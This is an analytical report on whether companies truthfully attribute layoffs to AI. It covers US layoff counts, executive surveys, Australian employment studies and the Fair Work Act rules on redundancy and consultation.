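TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026) repeats a count by the broadcaster CNBC of 23 large US companies that had announced AI layoffs. Shares in 56% of them had fallen, by an average of 25%. But 56% of 23 is 13 companies, close to the half you would expect by chance, and the average leaves out the companies whose shares rose. The newsletter Market Briefs also points to tariffs and the Iran war as reasons for the falls.

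None of this directly shows how investors would react to the same cuts with a different explanation, which a company needs to know when deciding what to say. The economist Eve Caroli and colleagues found in an older study that job-cut announcements in general caused hostile tweets and significant losses in market value. If ordinary layoffs lower the share price and AI layoffs leave it unchanged, naming AI may help after all. But the two studies cover different companies and periods, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Australian examples don't help much either, because WiseTech's shares rose on a day when it also reported good profits, and Qantas's rose as oil prices fell.

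Any reward from investors may also be brief. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what executives at US public companies said about AI on earnings calls with the AI specialists their companies employed, using data from 2016 to 2024. Talking about AI did not predict later hiring for it, and investors rewarded the talk in the short term but penalised it in the long term. The study concerns claims about investment, not layoffs, but a short-term reward might be enough to motivate an executive whose bonus depends on this year's share price. Believing that investors like AI can also give executives an incentive to name it, even if they are wrong.

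### Are the cuts based on results or on hopes?

Surveys suggest that executives expect AI to reduce staff much more often than it does. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* gives the clearest comparison. In its 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Some of those companies may have cut jobs in anticipation of what AI would do, so the share in which AI was already doing the work could be lower still. Expectations rose anyway, with 39% of respondents in 2026 predicting a reduction over the following year.

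In a Duke University survey of chief financial officers that Fortune (2026) reported in March, 44% of firms planned some AI-related job cuts during the year, but the researchers calculated that these would add up to only about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4% of the US total. They also found that firms overestimated how much AI had raised productivity, so a finance chief can overstate AI's role in job cuts without lying.

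Other surveys explain why companies have so few results to point to. Ma cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives believed AI had not yet made their companies more productive. According to Tom's Hardware, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman found that 67% of companies were still mainly planning or piloting AI, and that 53% of chief executives thought it was too early to judge the return, up from 41% a year earlier.

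Cutting jobs doesn't seem to improve the return on AI. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least US$1 billion, and 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce. Angelo (2026) reports that the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. If AI were doing the departed employees' work, the companies that cut jobs should generally be getting more out of it than those that didn't.

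A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research covers Australian, American, British and German employers. According to The HR Digest's summary, firms reported little impact from AI.

These surveys suggest that, at least until mid-2026, a typical "AI layoff" was more likely to happen because the company expected AI to replace workers than because AI had already replaced them. They don't show that any particular company made up its reason.

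### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Most of the headline numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023.

*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the firm's overall totals for November. The AI figures come from *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026), Fortune, and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

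| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | Nearly 55,000 | Just under 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | No more than about 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, but that overstates the change because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. If total cuts in 2026 had been as high as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12%.

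As Human Resources Director explains, the count records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure why they cut jobs. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs and cites AI, the count rises by 1,000 whether software does the work of 900 of those people or none. The count would also rise if AI became a more popular excuse.

The monthly figure is a poor measure of what AI can do. It rose 16-fold between October and November, when a few large employers made announcements. One was Procter & Gamble, which plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Many of the people in those jobs will presumably still be at work in 2028. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 announced cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so this one plan may account for much of the month's total.

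The count can also be too low. It leaves out companies that replace people with AI but give another reason, and jobs that employers never fill. The number of unfilled jobs could be large. In Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study, the whole effect was on hiring, not departures. *The Great Turnover* (2026) reports that in the Resume.org poll, 45% of hiring managers said AI had partly reduced their need for new staff, while only 9% said it had fully replaced some roles.

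### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

By August 2026, some American executives were explicitly saying that AI had not caused their layoffs. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reports that the online marketplace Etsy said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", and that Microsoft said AI was not replacing the people in 4,800 roles it had eliminated. Both added that AI was changing how their staff worked or the skills they needed. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company chose this framing deliberately.

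A year earlier, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce had said AI helped cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Such remarks had since become riskier. In an August CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 American adults, 61% thought AI would leave most people with fewer economic opportunities, and 21% expected more. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, warned that a reputation for trying to replace employees with software can "taint a company".

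Frightened employees can also make AI less useful. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of reviews on the workplace site Glassdoor and found that employees' attitudes to AI worsened sharply when their companies announced AI layoffs. Companies whose staff disliked AI also tended to be less productive. This is only a correlation, and badly run companies might have both problems. Still, a manager who needs staff to train the software to do their jobs would have reason not to mention that it may replace them.

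Some companies may want to hide their AI plans from competitors, which accounting researchers call "AI hushing". In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju tests whether pressure from rivals leads companies to overstate or understate their AI investments. The paper is about disclosures to investors, but a bank that had automated its loan checks might also not want to say how many people it no longer needed.

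Naming AI also prompts people to check the claim, whereas a reason such as "reducing duplication" is much harder to disprove. The Commonwealth Bank's call-centre staff contradicted its figures, and New York State asks employers about automation when they give notice of mass layoffs.

In Australia, NAB is the most plausible example of a company understating AI's role, because of Pete Steel's correction in parliament and the managers' refusal to tell the union whether AI was behind the October cuts. Telstra's international division is another possible example, though neither case proves that the company hid anything. But critics who are suspicious when Qantas mentions AI can't also treat NAB's silence as proof that AI played no part in its cuts.

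Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how the company would otherwise explain the cuts. Blaming AI makes a company look better than saying it is sending jobs to India because wages are lower, but it may alarm people more than saying the company is simplifying its structure. Australian companies that offshore work therefore have more reason to exaggerate AI's role than those that automate it at home.

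### Is the accusation overused?

Much of the evidence against the claim that AI is causing layoffs is already old. Gartner's figure of less than 1% is for 2025, the Duke survey came out in March 2026, and the data on Copilot end in June 2025. AI became much more capable during 2026, especially at programming, so a claim that was implausible in 2024 may now be true. For example, WiseTech's statement that some projects had shrunk from months to a day would have been hard to believe two years earlier.

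Even if AI caused every job cut that employers attribute to it, it would have replaced only a tiny part of the work it could do. Market Briefs cites an MIT study which estimated that AI could already do the work of 11.7% of the US labour market, and that was before the improvements of 2026. The 142,393 cuts that US employers attributed to AI between January and November are about 0.1% of the country's jobs.

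The companies that name AI have also changed. Andy Challenger says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that in November they included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms, and that they were connecting AI to long-term plans for how people would do the work. AI could plausibly save labour in insurance, which involves many forms and routine decisions.

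Critics can also mistake a company's honest overestimate of AI for dishonesty. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. This suggests that those companies expected AI to do the work and weren't only using it as an excuse.

These are good reasons not to dismiss a claim just because it mentions AI. But even a capable model can't process a company's invoices until someone connects it to the company's records and checks its work, and most companies in the Oliver Wyman survey hadn't got far beyond pilots. Nor do companies that use AI heavily always employ fewer people. *AI Isn't Killing Jobs* (Wood, 2026) describes a study that matched companies' card and bill payments with workforce data and found that the heaviest AI users were hiring more, though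 AI may not have caused the hiring, since growing companies can more easily afford it.

### What a stated reason is worth

A company's stated reason for cutting jobs is weak evidence unless it includes details that someone can check. Suppose 100 companies cut jobs, and AI is the main cause at 20 of them. Of those 20, 14 say so and six keep quiet to avoid alarming their staff. Of the other 80, 16 also name AI. So 30 companies name AI, and 14 of them are right. If a company names AI, the chance that AI is the main cause rises from 20% to 47%. If AI becomes a more popular excuse and 32 companies name it falsely, that chance is only 30%. A company's silence doesn't rule AI out either, because in the first example AI is the main cause at six of the 70 companies that don't name it.

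These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show why it's a mistake to believe every such claim or to ignore them all.

A detailed claim is stronger evidence because it is riskier to make falsely. Suppose a company names the AI system, describes the tasks it has taken over and gives figures that its own employees can check. If ten of the 20 companies where AI is the main cause could make such a claim, and only two of the other 80 would risk it, the chance that AI is the main cause rises to 83% for a company that makes one. Even a detailed claim can be wrong, as the Commonwealth Bank case shows.

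Statements that don't flatter the company also deserve more trust. Woolworths gained little goodwill by saying it was sending jobs to Asia, so there is little reason to doubt the claim. For the same reason, Qantas's statement that most of the work will go to teams in India is better evidence than its statement that AI will transform the work later.

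## Do national data show AI replacing Australian workers?

National data up to early 2026 do not show AI replacing Australian workers on a large scale. Employment in the occupations that AI could most easily automate has grown more slowly than in other occupations, but the difference is small and depends on how economists measure exposure to AI. Offshoring could explain some of the difference, because many of the office jobs that AI can do are also easy to move overseas.

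The most thorough study is *AI and employment in Australia*, which the federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published in July 2026. It examines whether the occupations most exposed to AI have grown more slowly since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### How exposure scores work

DEWR took its exposure scores from another government agency, Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA). Following an International Labour Organization method, JSA used a large language model to score how far such models could automate each task in an occupation. On a scale from 0 to 1, occupations scored between 0.10 and 0.81. Domestic cleaners and handypersons were among the lowest, while keyboard operators, telemarketers and filing clerks were at the top.

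A high score means AI could do much of the work, whether or not any employer uses it that way. The scores also ignore how important each task is. If a receptionist spends ten minutes a day typing letters and several hours greeting visitors, both tasks count equally towards the score.

JSA based its scores on an earlier generation of language models. DEWR points out that this matters only if AI has improved unevenly, because the study depends on how occupations rank against each other. AI has improved unevenly, with especially large gains in programming, so the ranking may already be out of date.

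### Growth in the most and least exposed jobs

DEWR sorted occupations by exposure to AI into five groups, each with the same number of occupations. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed group and 9.5% in the least exposed.

Employment in the most exposed group stopped growing, though it didn't shrink over the whole period. In February 2026 it was slightly below its February 2024 level, while employment in other groups continued to grow.

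Much of the weakness in the jobs most exposed to AI began before ChatGPT. This group includes many clerical jobs that have been in decline for years. Its share of all employment fell from 28.7% in February 2015 to 27.0% in February 2026, at a similar pace before and after ChatGPT. Its growth rate was already about 2 percentage points below that of the least exposed group in November 2022, and the gap had narrowed to 1.1 points by February 2026.

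The comparison also depends on employment in jobs that AI can't do. Aged and disabled carers are the largest occupation in the least exposed group, and Australia's health and care sectors expanded after the pandemic. If care homes hire thousands more workers, employment of accounting clerks will appear to fall behind even if nobody has automated any accounting.

Employment in individual occupations doesn't follow a clear pattern. Australia had fewer call-centre workers in February 2026 than in November 2022, but slightly more telemarketers. It had 199,000 software and applications programmers, 25% more than before ChatGPT, although programming is among the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. That count was too early to include the job cuts that WiseTech announced at the end of February and Atlassian announced in March.

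The study's most worrying finding is that unemployment among people from the most exposed occupations is no longer much lower than among people from the least exposed ones. The gap averaged 1.7 percentage points in the decade before the pandemic and was 1.2 points in November 2022. Three years later it was 0.2 points, the smallest in at least 20 years, mainly because more people from exposed occupations were out of work. But the gap had been closing since about the start of the pandemic, so AI can't explain all of the change.

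If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the mix of occupations would probably also be changing unusually fast. DEWR calculated what share of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the previous quarter's mix. This share fell from 5.9% in November 2022 to 5.5% in February 2026. The measure doesn't use exposure scores, so errors in those scores don't affect it.

Young people hadn't suffered much either, though many economists expect AI to affect them first. Employment among people aged 20 to 24 had grown slightly faster than among older people, partly because the young population was growing. The share of young graduates in jobs that normally require a degree had risen from 51.1% to 52.2% by November 2025.

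### What the 2% estimate means

DEWR built a statistical model of 355 occupations to separate any new effect from old trends, using quarterly employment figures from February 2015 to February 2026. The model adjusts for each occupation's usual size and for anything that affected all occupations equally in a given quarter. It compares how employment growth varied with exposure to AI before and after ChatGPT's release. If filing-clerk employment had fallen behind electrician employment at the same steady rate before and after the release, the model would show no effect.

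The model measures exposure in standard deviations, and an occupation one standard deviation above average is more exposed than roughly five in six others. Before ChatGPT's release, exposure made almost no difference to employment growth. Afterwards, each extra standard deviation went with growth about 0.14 percentage points lower per quarter. Over 13 quarters, this adds up to employment about 2% lower than if the earlier pattern had continued.

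Suppose an occupation with this much exposure would have employed 10,000 people in February 2026 if the earlier pattern had continued. The model implies that it employed about 9,800 instead. The difference of 200 jobs doesn't have to come from layoffs. If the occupation had 9,500 workers in 2022, it still grew, but employers hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of about 30 to about 330 missing jobs. The model can also detect only differences between occupations. If AI had removed 5% of the jobs in every occupation, the model would show no effect.

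DEWR also estimated the relationship between exposure and employment separately for each quarter. It found a statistically significant relationship in only one of the 31 quarters it tested before ChatGPT, but in six of the 13 afterwards, and all six were negative. The relationship was clearest in the latest quarters. This timing is probably the best reason to take the result seriously, since employers need time to adopt AI and the early models could do much less.

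### Which tests remove the result

The economists then changed the model in various ways to see whether the result held. For most of these tests, the table gives the p-value, which is the chance of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if exposure made no difference. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Change to the model | Estimated effect of exposure | Statistically significant? |
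|---|---|---|
| None | About 2% fewer jobs | Yes (p = 0.018) |
| Start in 2010 instead of 2015 | Slightly smaller | Yes (p = 0.019) |
| Ignore the first year after ChatGPT | Larger | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Leave out the pandemic period | Smaller | No (p = 0.14) |
| Leave out both the pandemic and the first year | About the same | Yes (p = 0.042) |
| Use the exposure scores of Felten and colleagues | Smaller | No (p = 0.25) |
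| Use Anthropic's exposure scores | Close to zero | No (p = 0.95) |
| Count hours worked instead of people | About the same | No (p = 0.07) |
| Count job advertisements instead of people | Positive | No (p = 0.09) |
| Use ordinary least squares, a simpler statistical method | None | No |

Three of these failures show that the evidence is weak, but they don't point to a different answer. The estimated fall in hours worked was about as large as the fall in employment and only narrowly missed statistical significance. Two other ways of calculating the uncertainty also made the result insignificant but left the estimate about the same.

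The alternative exposure scores are a bigger problem. Felten and colleagues' 2021 scores measure how closely AI is related to the abilities each job requires, without distinguishing between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. They rank psychologists among the most exposed workers, which makes them a poor guide to automation. Anthropic's scores are harder to dismiss because they are based on records of how people use its Claude models and give extra weight to automated use. If AI were replacing workers, the jobs in which people already use Claude this way should be among the first to shrink, but DEWR found almost no relationship between these scores and changes in employment.

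DEWR had good reasons to prefer the Australian scores to Anthropic's, which cover one company's products, classify tasks by American occupations, and are zero for more than half of all occupations. Still, the result appears with only one of the three measures, so it is tentative, as DEWR says.

The result does not depend on a few unusual occupations. DEWR ran the model 1,000 times on random selections of occupations, and the estimate was negative in just over 95% of runs. The result also held when DEWR controlled for how strongly each occupation had responded to past booms and slumps.

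Other Australian studies don't show greater harm to workers. A study by CSIRO, the national science agency, found no negative effects on employers' demand for workers. *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine?* (Gross 2026) used linked government records instead of a survey. According to DEWR's summary, pay and hiring were no worse overall in more exposed occupations, though employers may have been hiring fewer young people in them. Gross adds that, according to Anthropic, Australians are among the heaviest users of AI per person. Low use of AI therefore can't explain the small effects, although many people use it without their employer cutting any jobs.

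### What employers told the ABS

Statisticians can also ask employers directly, which avoids the problem of exposure scores. In August 2026 the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) added two questions about AI to its quarterly survey of job vacancies. About 82% of businesses said AI had not affected their number of vacancies, according to the ABS's *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026). Four per cent said AI had reduced it, and less than 1% said AI had increased it. About 13% were unsure, according to Information Age's *AI is reducing job vacancies in these Australian industries* (2026).

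Businesses in information media and telecommunications were the most likely to report fewer vacancies because of AI, at 16%. This industry includes telephone companies, broadcasters and software publishers. The next highest shares were 8% in wholesale trade and 6% in manufacturing. The share was only 5.2% in professional, scientific and technical services, which includes most IT jobs.

About 8% of employers expected AI to reduce their vacancies over the next 12 months, twice the share that had already seen a reduction. Another 1% expected an increase, and about two-thirds expected no effect.

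These answers are probably more candid than press releases, because a company can't impress investors with its answers to a statistical survey. But the survey counts businesses, not jobs. If a bank with 30,000 staff reports fewer vacancies and 24 cafés with ten staff each report no change, the survey would show an effect at only 4% of businesses, even though the bank employs 99% of the workers. The results also leave out businesses with fewer than five employees and those that didn't answer the questions. Leaving out the smallest businesses matters little here, since the companies accused of AI washing are among the largest in the country.

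The ABS also warns that the figures cover vacancies, not existing jobs. If a company replaces ten payroll clerks with software and wasn't advertising for more, it can truthfully report that AI had no effect on its vacancies. But the survey can capture jobs that employers never advertise, which Challenger's count of layoffs misses.

### The Reserve Bank's evidence

A staff note from the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the central bank, reached much the same view as DEWR. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major 2026), dated 9 November, found little evidence that AI had materially disrupted the labour market. It found tentative signs of weaker outcomes in occupations more exposed to AI, particularly for younger workers. The note gives Major's own analysis, not the RBA's official position.

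In a speech on the subject the same day, Sarah Hunter, the RBA's assistant governor for economics, said that job advertisements and employment were somewhat weaker in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the differences were modest and it was "too early to tell" whether AI had caused them. MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026) quotes the passage.

The DEWR and RBA findings are not independent, because Major used the same JSA scores as DEWR. The signs of weakness could therefore also depend on that choice of scores. The weaker job advertisements may not be new. DEWR found that advertisements were already growing more slowly in exposed occupations before ChatGPT, and that the link between exposure and slower growth weakened afterwards, if it changed at all.

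Hunter's other evidence came from the RBA's liaison program, in which staff regularly talk to businesses. The businesses indicated that AI had not yet affected headcount at most firms and they did not expect it to over the next year. Robson's *How to use the RBA's predictions to get ahead of the curve* reports that Hunter also said there was limited evidence that AI had raised productivity across the economy. This counts against widespread replacement, because if AI were doing the work of many former employees, the remaining ones should be producing noticeably more per hour.

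Businesses expected larger effects in the long run. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) describes an earlier survey of more than 100 medium-sized and large firms in the same program. The firms thought their spending on technology, especially AI, would eventually save labour. RBA governor Michele Bullock said they thought headcount might rise at first and then decline slightly, Capital Brief reported. More than 20% of the firms had already invested in AI and machine learning, and 80% expected to within three years, according to HCAMag's *RBA closely monitoring AI's impact on economy*.

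These expectations are much milder than WiseTech's plan to cut some teams by up to half. But the survey is a year old, and the firms answered it before AI improved so much in 2026.

### When AI helps workers instead of replacing them

A single score for exposure to AI can hide two opposite effects. SEEK, Australia's largest job-advertising site, analysed millions of advertisements for knowledge-based occupations and found that early-career opportunities had grown in occupations where AI mostly helps workers and shrunk in those where AI mostly does the work itself. *The AI jobs debate has a twist* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the growth seemed to be the stronger effect. The early-career share of advertisements for electronics engineers, for example, rose by 3.0 percentage points in 2025.

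Junior workers' share of job advertisements can rise even when there are fewer openings for them. For example, if employers advertise for 100 junior and 100 senior engineers one year and 90 junior and 60 senior engineers the next, the junior share rises from 50% to 60%.

SEEK's distinction could still help explain why DEWR found so little. Major notes that the occupations most exposed to automation also tend to be those where AI can help workers most. An accountant who uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time may lose work to it, or attract more clients by charging less. If both happen in the same occupation, the gains and losses partly cancel out in the employment figures.

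### Is the slowing economy a better explanation?

DEWR's data are probably out of date on the general rise in unemployment. They end in February 2026, when the unemployment rate was 4.2%. By October it had reached 4.9%, the highest since October 2021, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%* (2026). Employment fell by 36,400 in September and 43,500 in October, the largest two-month loss in five years.

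The RBA had raised interest rates five times during the year, taking its main rate to 4.85%, the highest in 18 years. The Straits Times' *Australia’s jobless rate hits five-year high* (2026) quotes State Street economist Krishna Bhimavarapu, who said the higher rates had first affected housing, confidence and other sensitive parts of the economy and were now "showing up clearly in the labour market". When rates rise, borrowers usually have less to spend, so businesses sell less and then stop hiring or cut staff.

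The rise came sooner than the RBA had expected. Earlier in November it had forecast unemployment of 4.7% in December and 5.0% in mid-2028, according to Xinhua's *Australian unemployment rate rises to 5-year high* (2026). One month above forecast is weak evidence that something besides interest rates is reducing employment. Most of the jobs lost in October were part-time. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Unemployment rate at 4.7% in September* (2026) shows that employment in September was still 1.2% higher than a year earlier.

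Interest rates rose in the same months that AI became much more capable, so the timing of changes in unemployment can't show whether AI caused them. The best way to separate the two effects would be to check whether occupations exposed to AI have done worse than others since February. DEWR couldn't update its study before late 2026 because the ABS was changing how it classifies occupations, so DEWR's model hasn't covered most of the year in which AI and unemployment changed most.

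The economic slowdown is a weaker explanation for DEWR's findings up to February, because unemployment was still low then and the findings held after controlling for booms and slumps. Changes in particular industries, such as the growth of care work, could still explain the findings.

Some people may also have lost their jobs because of AI without being replaced by it. In August another assistant governor, Chris Kent, said that booming investment in AI was one of the forces keeping interest rates higher, according to Michael West Media's *AI boom, productivity malaise making RBA’s job harder* (2026). If so, a shop assistant who loses a job because customers spend less when their mortgage payments are higher has lost it partly because of AI.

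The job cuts that led to the November accusations had barely begun to affect these figures. NAB announced its plan on 20 October, and Qantas expects its first changes by mid-2027. The ABS will publish the November statistics on 17 December (*Labour Force, Australia, October 2026*, 2026), and they may be the first to include many of the people leaving NAB. The slowing economy matters to the accusation mainly because it gives companies an ordinary reason to save money.

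### Exposed office jobs may also be easy to offshore

Offshoring could produce a similar pattern in the national data to automation. Raymond and Dillon suggested that the well-defined tasks companies tend to send overseas may also be the easiest to automate. Neither a language model nor an overseas worker can do physical, on-site work such as unblocking a drain or helping a patient out of bed.

The finance, procurement, marketing and human resources jobs in the Qantas deal illustrate the overlap. Accountants, accounting clerks, purchasing clerks and marketing professionals are among the ten largest occupations in DEWR's most exposed fifth, and human resource clerks are among the five most exposed occupations. If companies moved thousands of these jobs to India without automating anything, employment would fall in exposed occupations, and a model like DEWR's would show a negative effect of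 AI exposure.

Working from home makes it harder to tell whether AI is replacing workers. Major cautions that the jobs exposed to AI may also be those where home working has changed since the pandemic. A company that has learned to manage its payroll clerks through video calls may be readier to hire clerks in another country, so the same jobs could be exposed to AI, suited to home working and easy to offshore.

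Receptionists, checkout operators and retail managers are also in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, but companies can't easily move their work overseas. Researchers could give each occupation a second score for how easily its work could move overseas. If employment fell only in exposed occupations that are easy to move, offshoring would be the likelier cause. AI would be more plausible if employment fell equally among receptionists and accounting clerks, whose work is easier to move.

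The existing figures also give little sign that offshoring has greatly reduced office employment in Australia. The number of programmers, whose jobs are both exposed to AI and easy to offshore, rose by a quarter. Felten and colleagues' scores rank accountants and purchasing clerks among the five most exposed occupations, and employment in the occupations those scores rate as exposed didn't fall significantly. Large-scale offshoring of such jobs should have caused a fall, unless growth elsewhere offset it.

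The headline employment figures can't show how many jobs have gone overseas. If a Sydney clerk loses a job to someone in Manila, the survey records whether the clerk is unemployed or has found other work, but not where the old job went. The new ABS questions about vacancies cover AI but not offshoring.

Announcements by Qantas, Coles, Woolworths and NAB since September 2025 give a very rough idea of the scale. They add up to between 1,500 and 4,000 roles, depending on what "hundreds" means and whether NAB's planned 1,000 hires in Asia count as jobs moved from Australia. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the fall in employment in October alone. But the tally leaves out every other company, including any that moved work without announcing it, so the true total could be much larger.

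### What national averages can say about one company

A national average can't show whether a particular employer replaced its staff with AI. Suppose 50 employers each have 200 accounting clerks. Employment in the occupation would fall by 2% if one employer automated all 200 jobs and the others changed nothing, or if every employer cut four clerks. In the first case, that employer could truthfully say that AI had replaced a whole department, although the national effect was small.

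A single company's cuts are also too small to show up in national data. Atlassian cut about 480 jobs in Australia. Even if programmers had held all of them, that would be about 0.24% of the country's software and applications programmers, far less than such figures normally change between surveys.

Neither DEWR's study nor the slower growth in exposed occupations can therefore show whether Qantas's explanation is true. The government has cited the study as showing that AI isn't causing large-scale job losses. That is a fair summary of the data up to February, but it doesn't explain why a company signed a contract in November.

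The data are more useful for judging how surprising a company's claim is. Only 4% of businesses say AI has reduced even their vacancies, so a company that says AI has made hundreds of employees unnecessary is making an unusual claim. The claim is less surprising from a telecommunications or software company, since 16% of businesses in that sector reported fewer vacancies because of AI.

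## Does Australian law require an employer to give the true reason?

Australian law requires this only in part. An employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more people must give its reasons to the government and to the employees' unions, but it doesn't have to explain them to the public. Wrongly blaming AI doesn't by itself make a dismissal unlawful. A dismissed employee's case usually depends on whether the employer still needed the job done, whether it consulted, and whether it could have found the employee other work. The reason is decisive if it is one the law forbids, such as the employee's union activity.

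The main law is the Fair Work Act 2009. *AI and the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2026), a set of internal briefings from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, describes the Fair Work framework as "technology neutral". The same rules therefore apply whether an employer replaces its staff with software, sends their work to India or runs short of money.

### From the decision to the last day

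Suppose a company decides to dismiss 20 payroll clerks in Sydney and hire a contractor in Manila to do their work, but tells the press that AI is the reason. The Act doesn't stop the company from replacing the clerks, but it imposes duties before and after they leave. Only some of those duties involve giving a reason.

| Step | What the company must say about its reasons |
|---|---|
| Public announcement | Nothing, under employment law |
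| Consultation | All relevant information about the change, if an award or enterprise agreement requires consultation |
| Notice to the government | The reasons for the dismissals, if there are 15 or more |
| Notice to unions | The same reasons |
| Letter of dismissal | Nothing; it must give the date |
| Redundancy pay | Nothing |
| Defence to an unfair dismissal claim | Why it no longer needed the job |

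An award sets minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation, while an enterprise agreement sets them for a particular employer. If neither requires consultation, the employer has no general duty to consult individual employees, according to HRD's *Questionable choice?* An award usually covers payroll clerks but may not cover the executive who runs their department.

Section 530 of the Act requires an employer to notify Services Australia, the agency that pays unemployment benefits, when it decides to dismiss at least 15 people for economic, technological, structural or similar reasons. The company must list its reasons, the number and types of employees affected, and the timing. Knowingly giving the government false information can be a crime, so an invented AI explanation would be most dangerous in this notice. But the notice isn't a public statement, and a company could truthfully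 write "restructure" on it while talking about AI to journalists.

Under section 531, the company must also notify any union that represents affected members and give it a chance to discuss ways to avoid the dismissals or reduce their effects. If the company doesn't, the Fair Work Commission can make orders to put the employees and the union in the position they would have been in if it had. The Commission can't use this power to reinstate anyone or award severance pay. It also can't make the company hand over commercially sensitive information unless the recipient gives an enforceable promise to keep it secret.

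The company should also look for other work for the clerks. If it finds none and makes them redundant, the Act sets their minimum redundancy pay at four weeks' wages after one year of service, rising to 16 weeks after nine years and then falling to 12 weeks after ten. Most businesses with fewer than 15 staff don't have to pay it. The amount is the same whether AI, offshoring or falling sales caused the redundancy.

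An employee who turns down another job can lose their redundancy pay. Mondaq's *Can redundancy pay be denied?* describes a 2026 case in which an electrical engineer at the construction company Civmec rejected an alternative role and received none. The Commission judges objectively whether the offer was acceptable, so the new job doesn't have to be identical to the old one or one the employee wants.

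### When consultation must begin

The Fair Work Commission explained the usual award rule on consultation in *Leesa Zaicos v Tamworth Dementia Respite Service Inc* (2025). The duty to consult begins once the employer has made "a definite decision" to make major changes that are likely to have significant effects on employees, such as job losses. The employer must then discuss the changes with the people affected and give them all relevant information in writing. The standard award clause lets the employer withhold confidential information if disclosure would harm its interests.

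Consulting people after a definite decision may still save their jobs, because deciding to reorganise a department is different from deciding to dismiss a particular person in it. The law firm Cooper Grace Ward (2026) says employees must have a genuine opportunity to suggest alternatives before an "irreversible decision to dismiss". It cites *Orientile v Zhang*, a 2026 appeal in which the Commission confirmed that small businesses have to consult too.

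This timing makes it harder to complain about what Qantas told the ASU in August. If the airline was still negotiating with Accenture, it probably hadn't yet made a definite decision, so a duty to consult worded like the award's wouldn't have begun. By November it had a deal, and the staff could do much less to change the plan. But an enterprise agreement can require earlier consultation, and the answer would then depend on its wording.

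The Commission has been strict about employers that don't consult at all. Leesa Zaicos managed operations at a struggling service for carers of people with dementia. Its administrator dismissed her by letter on 23 April 2025, effective the same day, while she was on leave with a workplace injury. A deputy president of the Commission rejected her claim, partly because consulting her wouldn't have saved the job. In October an appeal panel overturned that decision. It held that a redundancy isn't genuine if the employer had a duty to consult and didn't, even when consultation would have made no difference.

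Consultation can also fail because it comes too late or is only a formality. Curran (2023), in *Failure to redeploy overseas decisive*, explains that under principles from a 2021 decision by a panel of Commission members, employees don't get a veto, but the employer must take their views into account when it decides. At Isoton, the company in Curran's article, managers told a software engineer in an online meeting that her job was redundant and confirmed it by email the next day. The Commission called this process "perfunctory".

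But a short consultation can be enough. HRD's *Outsourcing to overseas provider* describes a travel company that held a group meeting in September 2024 about its restructure. It met a software developer individually on 25 November and asked for her feedback by the next day. She called the process "superficial and predetermined", but the Commission was satisfied with the consultation.

A false AI explanation could make consultation less useful. Payroll clerks who are told that software will do their work may question the software or ask to be trained to run it. If they knew the work was going to Manila, they could instead suggest keeping it in Sydney with fewer people or simpler procedures. The offshoring plan is surely "relevant information" in that case. A union could therefore argue that the company breached its duty to consult by withholding the plan, though not simply by citing AI.

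### The test of a genuine redundancy

An employee who thinks a dismissal was unfair generally has 21 days to apply to the Commission. Employees normally qualify if they have worked for the employer for at least six months (a year at a small business) and either are covered by an award or enterprise agreement or earn less than a set threshold. The claim fails if the employer shows that the dismissal was a "genuine redundancy".

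Section 389 of the Act defines genuine redundancy. The employer must have "no longer required the person's job to be performed by anyone" because of a change in what the business needed to operate, and must have carried out any duty to consult in an award or agreement. Even then, the redundancy isn't genuine if it would have been reasonable to redeploy the employee within the business or an associated company.

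"Genuine" therefore has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. An employer with an honest reason can still fail the test because it didn't consult. It can also pass after giving the press a misleading explanation.

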